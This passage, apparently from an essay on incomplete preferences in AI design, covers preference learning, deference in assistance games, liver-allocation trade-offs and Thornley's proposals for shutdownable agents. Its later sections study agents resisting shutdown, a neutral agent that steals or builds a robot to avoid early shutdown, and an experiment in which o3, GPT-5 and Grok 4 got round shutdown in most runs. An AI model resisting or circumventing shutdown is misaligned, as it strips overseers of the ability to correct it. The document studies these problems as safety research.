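Suppose annotators split evenly between x and y, and 95% of them choose x⁺, a slightly improved x, over x. The formula gives x and y the same reward and x⁺ about 2.9 more, so it predicts that 95% will also choose x⁺ over y. This would be reasonable if x and y were tied. If they were unranked, the small improvement would not make x⁺ better than y, and annotators might still split almost evenly between them. No single reward function can fit all three results.

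A single choice is weak evidence of a preference. Wang says that someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked arbitrarily, or come to prefer it after more thought. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that annotators sometimes answer when they have no preference.

Pairwise choices also hide disagreement between annotators. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that when annotators' preferences differ, no finite set of pairwise choices identifies the different types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. Wang's proposal is affected because a unanimity ensemble needs the separate rankings, not just their average.

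People's choices also leave out their reasons. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preference data can record that one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another group ranks them the other way, but can't record the arguments on each side. Those arguments could help a designer decide whether both rankings are admissible or one of them rests on a mistake.

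### How a rational person comes to look irrational

Forced choices can also affect whether a system accepts supervision. Benavoli and colleagues study this with an assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but must learn it from her choices. The robot considers replacing the current course of action, o, with a new one, x. It can go ahead, do nothing or defer to the person, who then either allows x or switches the robot off and keeps o.

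Suppose the robot is certain that taking action x is worth 10 to her and that doing nothing, o, is worth 4, and that she picks the worse option by mistake one time in ten. Deferring to her is then worth 9.4 on average, less than the 10 it gets by going ahead with x. If x is instead equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, going ahead is worth 5 on average and doing nothing is worth 4, but deferring is worth 6.5 because she usually knows which option is better. In general, if the person sometimes errs and the robot is certain of her utility, deferring is never the robot's best action. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that used only a single best estimate of her utility never deferred.

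Benavoli and colleagues then consider a person who makes no mistakes but has two utility functions. If she has to choose between options that the two functions rank differently, she combines the functions, giving the first a weight w and the second 1 − w. Her weight varies a little from one choice to the next. It averages t, and a number s measures how steady it is. If x is better than y by d₁ on the first function and by d₂ on the second, she chooses x with a probability of roughly

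Φ((t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂) / (τ × |d₁ − d₂|)),

where τ² = t(1 − t)/s and Φ is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. A learner sees someone with a single utility function, the average of the two, who makes random errors. The errors seem to be largest where her functions conflict most.

For example, one person could have both Ann's and Ben's numbers from the earlier welfare table. With t = 1/2 and s = 25, her weight usually stays within about 0.1 of one half.

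| Pair | Scores on her first function | Scores on her second function | Her true ranking | How often she picks the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and z | 10 and 6 | 2 and 5 | unranked | 76% |
| x and y | 10 and 8 | 2 and 8 | unranked | under 1% |
| y and z | 8 and 6 | 8 and 5 | y is better | almost always |

The learner misinterprets both unranked pairs. It treats her choices between x and z as an unsteady preference for x, and her choices between x and y as a firm preference for y. If it is certain of its estimate, it will also choose x over z without asking her, because it treats the 24% of choices where she picks z as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current methods of collecting preferences are flawed from the start.

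### What recording the gap restores

Suppose instead that the person can say two options are unranked, and the robot tracks both utility functions. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she is rational, deferring to her is never dominated, meaning no other action is better by both functions. They regard this as essentially the same result as for a single utility function.

An uncertain robot with one objective function always does best by deferring to a rational person, but with two functions, deferring is only one of the maximal actions, meaning those that no other action beats. Suppose the robot could replace the current arrangement, z, with x. Going ahead is also maximal, because x is better on the first function. If the robot may take any maximal action, it may go ahead without asking.

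So a designer who wants the robot to ask has to add a rule telling it to. Benavoli and colleagues have the robot take no action when it can't compare its options, and assume that the person keeps the current arrangement unless the new one is better. These assumptions prevent the robot from imposing an unranked change, but they favour the status quo, as the strong Pareto rule did when Ann and Ben tried to choose starting from their existing position.

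### Livers and the choice of a policy

Sometimes people can settle the hard choice in advance and let the system apply the result. *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, by Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, simulates how the United States might allocate livers from dead donors. They compared seven kinds of rule, using records of patients and donated organs from 2010 and 2011, and averaged 20 runs for each version of a rule.

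One kind of rule first offers the liver to the most urgent patients within 600 nautical miles, then ranks everyone else in the country by

score = medical urgency − λ × distance from the donor's hospital.

Suppose one patient has an urgency of 35 and is 500 miles away, and another has an urgency of 31 and is 50 miles away. If λ is 0.005, the first patient scores 32.5 and the second 30.75, so the first gets the liver. If λ is 0.01, they score 30 and 30.5, so the second gets it. Once someone has chosen λ, the rule ranks all these patients, and choosing between them isn't hard unless their scores tie exactly. Wang points out that the hard choice is which rule to adopt.

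In the 2020 study, Bertsimas and colleagues recorded what each version of the liver distribution policy would do to deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and the share of livers going to patients at each level of illness. They plotted the results as trade-off curves, which exclude any version that another beats on every measure. They left the choice among the remaining versions to policymakers.

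Mankowski and Wood give figures for a similar comparison in a separate study of three allocation rules, each run ten times. Two of the rules use a "gravity" formula.

| Average result | Current rule | Regular gravity rule | Gaussian gravity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths on the waiting list | 1,263 | 1,247 | 1,090 |
| Transplants | 6,118 | 6,201 | 6,091 |
| Median transport distance in miles | 93 | 54 | 233 |
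| Livers transported by air | 51% | 40% | 74% |
| Variance between areas in how ill patients are at transplant | 10.8 | 6.1 | 4.5 |

The regular gravity rule is better than the current one on every measure, though for deaths and transplants the ranges across the ten runs overlap. A policymaker can therefore discard the current rule without weighing one outcome against another. But neither gravity rule beats the other on every measure. Compared with the regular rule, the Gaussian rule leads to 157 fewer deaths on the waiting list and more equal access, but also to 110 fewer transplants and about 2,000 more flights.

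For each death it avoids, the Gaussian rule results in 13 more flights and 0.7 fewer transplants. If every admissible set of weights makes this a good exchange, the Gaussian rule is better and the choice is not hard. Otherwise the rules remain unranked. A trade-off curve cannot settle this because it compares each measure separately, which leaves more pairs unranked than most people would.

In 2018 the network that runs American organ allocation began moving all its policies towards scoring systems of this kind. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* describes a tool that lets policymakers explore the trade-offs among possible versions. Leaving the choice to policymakers seems sensible, since they have time to deliberate and have to answer for the result. However, the version they choose then settles the unranked comparisons for every patient.

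### Ask, pick or change aims

A self-driving car may face a hard choice at any moment, whereas policymakers can debate a rule for years. Wang describes three ways to handle a choice that a system has identified as hard, each with limits.

The system can ask a human, as Chang recommends. But handing every hard choice to the driver would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car and could cause accidents, and Wang thinks that automated trading, healthcare and military systems may face similar problems. Asking also takes the person's time. Benavoli and colleagues show that if the burden of each message is counted, a robot that is certain about her utility never defers, even when she makes no mistakes. She also may not have an answer, because if all her reasons leave two options unranked, she faces the same hard choice as the system did.

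Picking at random is quick, uses few resources, and may sometimes be fairer. It suits a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona but not a choice like the one Sartre's student faced. Wang adds that randomising cuts the link between a system's internal states and what it does, which would make it harder to hold the system accountable, assuming it should be. A system that repeatedly picked at random would also be exposed to the souring pump unless it remembered what it had turned down.

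Finally, the system could revise its own aims until it preferred one of the options. Wang thinks that people resolve hard choices this way when they reconsider what matters to them. No known technology lets AI systems do the same, a limitation he calls the Resolution Problem. Some systems can adjust their own reward functions, but only within a framework set by their designers. Wang is also unsure that anyone should build a system that could do more, because its aims might drift from ours and would be harder to track. He lists possible gains and risks but doesn't recommend for or against building one.

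Letting a system change its weights only within the admissible range would avoid the worst of these dangers. But a system that allocates livers or drives a car makes decisions for other people, and its commitment to one set of weights would not bind them, just as Ann's commitment does not bind Ben. Where designers can foresee the hard choices, it seems better to ask people before the system goes into use, as in the liver case.

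### Putting the aims in order

If each aim has its own complete scale, designers can also avoid gaps by putting the aims in a lexical order, in which each aim only breaks ties left by those above it. Benavoli and colleagues suggest, for example, that a developer's instructions to a language model could take strict priority over a user's, and they apply the same idea to shutdown commands.

A large weight on the first aim isn't enough to give it strict priority. Suppose a system gets 100 points for obeying a rule and up to 10 for each task it completes. Breaking the rule gives a higher score once it makes more than ten additional full-value tasks possible. A larger bonus for obeying only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. An infinite bonus would give good and bad work the same total score whenever the rule is obeyed, since infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 10. A lexical order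 avoids both problems by keeping the aims on separate scales.

Lexical priority has the same drawback here as in population ethics. If "do not kill" has strict priority, a robot might refuse to fetch a coffee by car, because every car journey carries some small chance of killing somebody. Benavoli and colleagues think that lexical priority works best for simple, clear instructions, and that aims such as being harmless are harder to order because their meaning varies with the situation.

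In Constitutional AI, developers train a model to follow a list of principles written in ordinary language. Wang argues that the trade-offs among these principles take place during training, through reward models that still reduce everything to one number. If so, even a strict order of priority among the principles could become a set of weights in the trained system.

Benavoli and colleagues note that lexical orders can be combined with gaps in the ranking. A system could give a few clear rules strict priority and use a unanimity ensemble to compare options that do equally well by those rules. This would limit strict priority to the cases where it does least harm, though the system would still need a way to settle the hard choices that remain.

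### Do language models have gaps of their own?

A language model's training objective may be complete even though its choices are inconsistent. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), twelve models chose between investments with different average returns and risks. Their choices were transitive, or nearly so, and all the models avoided risk. But moving an option within the list could change how strongly a model favoured it, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly it preferred one of the original two over the other.

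Buchanan and Foster also measured "completeness", but in a much weaker sense than the usual condition. Their measure is the probability that the model answers with one of the listed options, so a model that could not rank A and B would get a perfect score by naming each half the time.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for cycles in the choices of seven open models, all much smaller than the strongest commercial systems. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, two about facts, one about jokes and one about moral dilemmas. In the moral task, they had to say which of two people a runaway car should hit. One model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

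Random errors around a single ranking can produce a cycle, so Chawla and colleagues tested for a pattern that such errors cannot produce. If a model chooses a over b at least half the time and b over c at least half the time, then a single ranking with independent random errors implies that it should choose a over c at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The models broke this condition much more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and the order of the options stayed the same. The small improvement example also breaks it, because annotators choose x⁺ over x 95% of the time and x over y half the time, but x⁺ over y only about half the time.

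Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better. On their account, the model draws one ranking at random for each comparison and follows it, apart from some random answers. They call this a "parliament of thoughts", which resembles the set of admissible rankings behind an incomplete ranking. But a user who asks a question gets the verdict of whichever ranking the model draws, whereas under unanimity the model would give a verdict only if all the rankings agreed.

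The mixture need not reflect conflicting values. In one factual task, which asked which of two American cities has more people, four of the seven models needed the equivalent of about two or more rankings to explain their answers, even though there is a single correct ranking. Six of the seven did in the moral task. Their cycles there may come from unranked options or from the same unreliability that makes models inconsistent about cities. Asking the models about slightly improved versions of the same options, and letting them answer "neither", would better test whether the options are unranked. Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases or say they are picking at random, but their experiment required an answer each time.

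Models are also poor at recognising gaps in people's preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a person's stated preferences and asked questions that those preferences did not always settle. Accuracy was much lower on the unsettled questions, and close to zero in several settings.

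Suppose someone ranks a over b over c over d, and the question is whether she prefers a and d together or b and c together. Her ranking of single items doesn't settle this. On almost every question of this kind, all four models chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle had only one item and the other had 20. In effect, they assumed a lexical order that they hadn't been given, usually without mentioning that this was an assumption.

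Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that answer when the preferences did settle the question. Newer models may do better. The experiment did not test whether models can tell an unstated preference from one that does not exist. An assistant needs to tell them apart to know whether asking the user would help. She can supply a preference she has not mentioned, but she may have none to report when two options are unranked.

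## Can incomplete preferences make an AI system both useful and willing to be shut down?

In the assistance game, the person's preferences had gaps, and the robot had to learn about them. Thornley wants designers to put gaps into an AI agent's own preferences, so that it does not rank shutting down early against shutting down late. He hopes that such an agent would do useful work and still let people switch it off.

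### Why a useful agent cares about the button

Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems that suggest this is hard.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to make them press it. The agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent plans by backward induction and doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the effects.

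The second theorem implies that if an agent has complete preferences and discriminates finely enough between outcomes to be useful, it will often have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed. In an essay with the same main title, *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley gives a short version of the proof. Suppose an agent that earns money for its user prefers a long run that earns $3 to one that earns $2, and one that earns $2 to one that earns $1. If its preferences are complete and it ranks a certain short run equal to the $2 long run, it must prefer the $3 long run to the short run, and the short run to the $1 long run. So it can rank the short run equal to at most one of the long runs, and in every other case it has a preference about whether the button is pressed.

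The third theorem adds that the more patient an agent is, the more it will pay now to influence the button later.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the first theorem's assumption that the agent doesn't care whether it interferes with shutdown. An agent that respected people's wishes would care whether it had defied a request to shut down, and would also take the request as a sign that carrying on was dangerous. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul than leave it but drops it when told to. He is right that the theorem doesn't show that such agents will resist shutdown. But Thornley's proposal is meant for agents whose training has failed to give them this respect. Thornley thinks a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown would be hard to train, because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. For example, an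 agent resists if it avoids shutdown by manipulating a user, but not if it does so by satisfying her.

### No preference between different lengths

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives up completeness. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time before the agent shuts down. He proposes training agents to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths.

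He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers x to y if it would always choose x over y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. The money-making agent would always choose $3 over $2 when the runs are the same length, but would choose at random between a long run with $3 and a short run with $1.

Most gaps in preference close when one option improves enough, but the gaps in Thornley's proposal never do. He compares them to Bader's view in population ethics that populations of different sizes are never comparable. As a theory of value, Bader's view has the same absurd results as Parfit's first proposal. But an agent's preferences only have to make it behave well, even if they would be false as a theory of value.

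An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown would be no use. Thornley replies that competent agents will not face a choice between fixed lengths of time before shutdown in the real world, because they will be uncertain how long they will last whatever they do. Resisting might mean a 1% chance of early shutdown and a 99% chance of late shutdown, and allowing it might mean the reverse. If an agent gave some length a probability of exactly zero and updated its beliefs in the standard way, no evidence could lead it to expect that length. So in practice the agent will choose between lotteries over the same set of lengths, and the proposal allows it to have preferences between those.

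### Neutrality

Suppose designers fail to give the agent good aims and it wants only paperclips. It can allow shutdown or spend resources worth one paperclip on resisting.

| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

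An agent that maximises its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley instead wants the agent to satisfy Neutrality, which requires it to choose one option over another if the first is at least as good given each length and better given some length, regardless of how likely each option makes each length. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip at both lengths, so a neutral agent allows it. Thornley argues that a neutral agent would allow shutdown in almost every situation, because resisting takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could nearly always use for its own aims.

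The lack of preference between lengths doesn't imply Neutrality by itself. Thornley reaches it, and then a stronger condition called Neutrality+, by adding assumptions.

| Conclusion | Added assumptions |
|---|---|
| The agent has preferences only between lotteries over the same set of lengths | Negative Dominance; no cycles of preference; if the agent has any preference between lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap, it also has one in certain clear cases |
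| Neutrality | If the agent lacks a preference between some lotteries, it won't pay to shift probability between them |
| Neutrality+ | Expected utility within each length; a common scale across lengths; transitivity; a restricted form of Independence |

The first row relies on the principle that Lederman defends and that Francis and Gustafsson reject, but Thornley says designers could also train for its conclusion directly. The argument depends mostly on the assumption in the second row. Thornley illustrates it with an ice cream shop that picks your flavour by spinning a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.

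This is convincing if the flavours are equally good but much less so if they are unranked. Suppose the paperclip agent has two admissible utility functions. Both count paperclips, but one adds 10 for a late shutdown and the other adds 10 for an early one. Each early result in the paperclip table is then unranked against each late one. On the first function, resisting shutdown scores 10.8 on average and allowing it scores 2.2. On the second, resisting scores 2.8 and allowing scores 10.2. Resisting and allowing are unranked, so an agent that may take any maximal option may resist. An agent with preference gaps of this familiar kind can therefore lack a preference between the lengths and still give up something to shift probability between them.

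Thornley also argues that training would remove such behaviour, because users would not want an agent to bribe a barista to give it one of two identical cups of coffee rather than the other. But identical cups are also a case of indifference, not a preferential gap, so it would be better to test whether an agent trained to have gaps would refuse to pay.

### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality alone would not make an agent very useful, because it does not apply when one option is better if shutdown comes early and the other is better if it comes late. For example, the agent might have to choose between earning its user $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running.

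Neutrality+ fills this gap. It ranks a lottery X by

Σₗ uₗ(X),

where uₗ(X) is the expected utility of X if shutdown comes at length l. Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Here the investment scores 0 + 3 and the quick dollar scores 1 + 1, so the agent invests. Thornley's proof takes four steps in this case.

1. Make the investment slightly worse, so that it pays $2.50 instead of $3, and make the two lengths equally likely. By Neutrality, the original investment is better.
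2. Move $1.25 of the late payment to the short run, so that the lottery pays $1.25 at either length. On a common scale, this leaves the agent indifferent.
3. By Neutrality, this lottery is better than taking the quick dollar, which pays $1 at either length.
4. By transitivity, the investment is better than the quick dollar.

The common scale has to come from training. Designers would train the agent to be indifferent between two coin tosses, one that adds a dollar only if the run is short and one that adds a dollar only if it is long. By using different amounts in the two tosses, they could make the agent act as if early shutdown were unlikely, which would encourage it to invest.

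An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ acts like an expected utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will shut down. It can still have accurate beliefs about its influence, because it doesn't act on them. Its preferences are complete between the options it will meet in real use. It lacks preferences between some options it meets in training, and this is supposed to shape how it ranks the options it meets in real use.

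### Rewarding variety

Designers usually train agents in settings where some fixed way of acting is always best, so they need a different reward to produce random choices. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, give an agent a long series of runs in the same environment and reduce its reward for lengths it has already chosen often. In run number i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

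λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most coins the agent could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has just made two short runs earns 0.9 times the normal reward for a third, but about 1.11 times the normal reward for a long run. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't remember its earlier runs. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose a length at random with equal probability, and then collect as many coins as possible.

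They tested this on simple agents that move around a small grid. In the main example a run lasts four moves, unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The grid contains coins worth 1, 2 and 3, and the agent can reach the last only in a long run. They measured usefulness as the share of coins the agent collected out of those available in a run of the length it chose. They measured neutrality by the randomness of its choice of length,

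−Σₗ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability of length l. With two lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.

Ten agents trained on an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time. They scored 0.94 for usefulness and 0.20 for neutrality. Ten agents trained on the new reward scored 0.90 for usefulness and 0.99 for neutrality, and learned about as quickly.

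Designers won't always know m in practice. When Thornley and colleagues left it out and varied the value of one coin from a tenth to ten times that of the other, neutrality stayed above 0.5, so the agents chose the less likely length at least 11% of the time. Rough estimates of m might therefore be enough. But these agents stored a separate rule for each situation and trained on one grid at a time, so the results provide little evidence about how agents would behave in unfamiliar situations.

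### Tests on language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 other grids. They also turned the grids into multiple-choice questions for a language model, which had to decide whether to press the button and which coin to collect.

| System trained on the new reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
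|---|---|---|
| Network trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Network trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The networks were 11% and 18% more useful than networks trained on an ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

The safety question is whether an agent will give something up to influence its shutdown. Cullen and colleagues' online summary, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports a test of this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in a setting unlike their training.

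| Measure | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | Qwen | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| | Llama | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of questions on which paying was the likeliest answer | Qwen | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| | Llama | 0.53 | 0.00 |

This is the best evidence so far for the assumption that agents with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to get one rather than another. Training the models to choose between lengths at random made them less willing to do so, even though they hadn't been trained on choices where they had to give something up. But a neutral agent would never make that sacrifice, and Qwen still would about three times in ten, which is far too often for an agent that could really interfere with its own shutdown.

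### The price of ignoring shutdown

Thorstad mainly objects that the proposal makes agents worse at their work. In the coin example, an agent that always pressed the button would collect 3, while a perfectly neutral one would average 2.5. If the late coin were worth 300, the neutral agent would still miss it half the time, yet it would get a perfect usefulness score because it is compared only with other runs of the same length. Thorstad likens the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he ends up in jail, he will be better off if he doesn't pay his taxes. That reasoning ignores how paying affects his chance of going to jail.

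Thornley's reply about lotteries deals with the random choices, since agents in real use should rarely face a choice between fixed lengths. It doesn't deal with the tax problem. In his own example, an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2. If it earns the money legally, it has a 99% chance of surviving to earn another $100. If it steals, the chance is 1%. The legal option earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but the neutral agent steals, because stealing earns more both if it is shut down ($2 rather than $1) and if it survives ($102 rather than $101).

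He accepts this drawback but notes that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it to value honesty. They could then remove its faults one at a time. This is an advantage over an agent that resists correction, but it helps only with mistakes that people notice and can undo, and a reckless agent might do permanent damage on its first attempt.

The recklessness does not apply to other dangers. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being hit by a car does not count. A neutral robot can still wait for the traffic to clear, because an accident would reduce what it achieves before the signal comes.

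### Long plans and more capable agents

An agent can be neutral at each choice and still arrange in advance to resist shutdown. In a case that Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, an agent will receive news early on that is equally likely to be good or bad, and it will earn $2 either way. If the news is bad, it will earn nothing more and shut down late. If the news is good, it has an 80% chance of shutting down early, but will earn another $3 if it shuts down late. Before the news arrives, the agent can build a robot that would resist early shutdown after good news, cutting the chance of it from 80% to 20%.

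| Option | Average earnings if shutdown is early | Average earnings if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|
| Don't build | $2 | $2.50 |
| Build | $2 | $3.33 |

With the robot, a larger share of late shutdowns follow good news, so the expected outcome given late shutdown is better. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot. Yet once the news had arrived, the agent would not give anything up to resist shutdown, whether the news was good or bad. Its preferences violate the full Independence condition, and money pumps exist for agents that violate that condition.

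Thornley answers that building the robot will cost something. If it costs $1, an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ won't build it. But on the figures in the table, the agent would still build the robot if it cost less than about 42 cents. He adds that a neutral agent will choose the cheapest method and won't pay extra to hide it, so people would probably notice.

The agent's beliefs about its own power cause a similar problem. Suppose surviving after resisting shutdown would be a sign that the agent is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. Resisting then scores 0 + 10 and allowing shutdown still scores 1 + 3, so on a common scale Neutrality+ favours resisting. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little into resisting, because surviving after a feeble attempt would be an even better sign of its power. He also thinks surviving after allowing shutdown would be good news, since it would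 suggest that people are willing to let the agent carry on.

More capable agents would have more opportunities of this kind, and they could also create other agents. Thornley points out that exact copies would be neutral too, and that making a capable agent that isn't neutral would probably take a conspicuous training process. But an agent that could hire existing AI systems would not need to train any. Those systems might resist shutdown for their own reasons, even if the neutral agent had hired them only to make paperclips.

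Capable agents might also complete their preferences, but they don't need to do so to avoid money pumps, because they can stick to a plan instead. Petersen's limit on how far past choices can settle later ones also suits this design, because trajectories of different lengths fall into separate classes. But the limit protects only the agent's lack of preference between those trajectories, not its refusal to give anything up to change when it is shut down. Thornley hopes both will survive, mainly because the conditions are simple, which he thinks makes them easier to train than human values. Tests using gridworlds and multiple-choice questions can't show whether he is right about agents that understand their training.

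### Strict priority for the shutdown instruction

Benavoli and colleagues would make the agent obedient rather than neutral. They attach a shutdown instruction to each of a robot's options and first suppose that the person's preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task. The robot's utility is then the value of the task plus the value of being on or off. If being on has the higher value, the robot has a reason to stay on when she wants it off, and if being off has the higher value, it has a reason to stop when she wants it to work.

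They conclude that the value of shutting down must depend on what she has said. They also give the instruction lexical priority over the task, since a valuable enough task could outweigh any finite penalty for disobeying.

A lexical ranking can be complete, but it gives up the Archimedean property, by which enough of a lesser good outweighs any amount of a greater one. The robot can also take the risk of shutdown into account, so it has a reason not to steal if stealing would make people switch it off. But it has to recognise what counts as evading an instruction, and this difficulty led Thornley to look for simpler conditions. Benavoli and colleagues admit that preferences that depend on the instruction are hard to learn from people's choices. If the priority covered only instructions already given, the robot would also be free to discourage people from giving one.

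Telling a model to put shutdown first does not guarantee that it always will. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 still got round it in 2% of runs. In a later test of three models at Google DeepMind, the resistance stopped entirely when the prompt explained that they could comply by asking for the next problem as usual. Much of the resistance may have come from unclear instructions rather than a preference for staying on.

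The two proposals can support each other. Thornley expects designers to try to train an aversion to resisting shutdown, and he offers neutrality as protection in case that aversion is weak or patchy. Even a weak aversion makes resisting less attractive to the agent, and a neutral agent won't accept even a small disadvantage to change when it shuts down.
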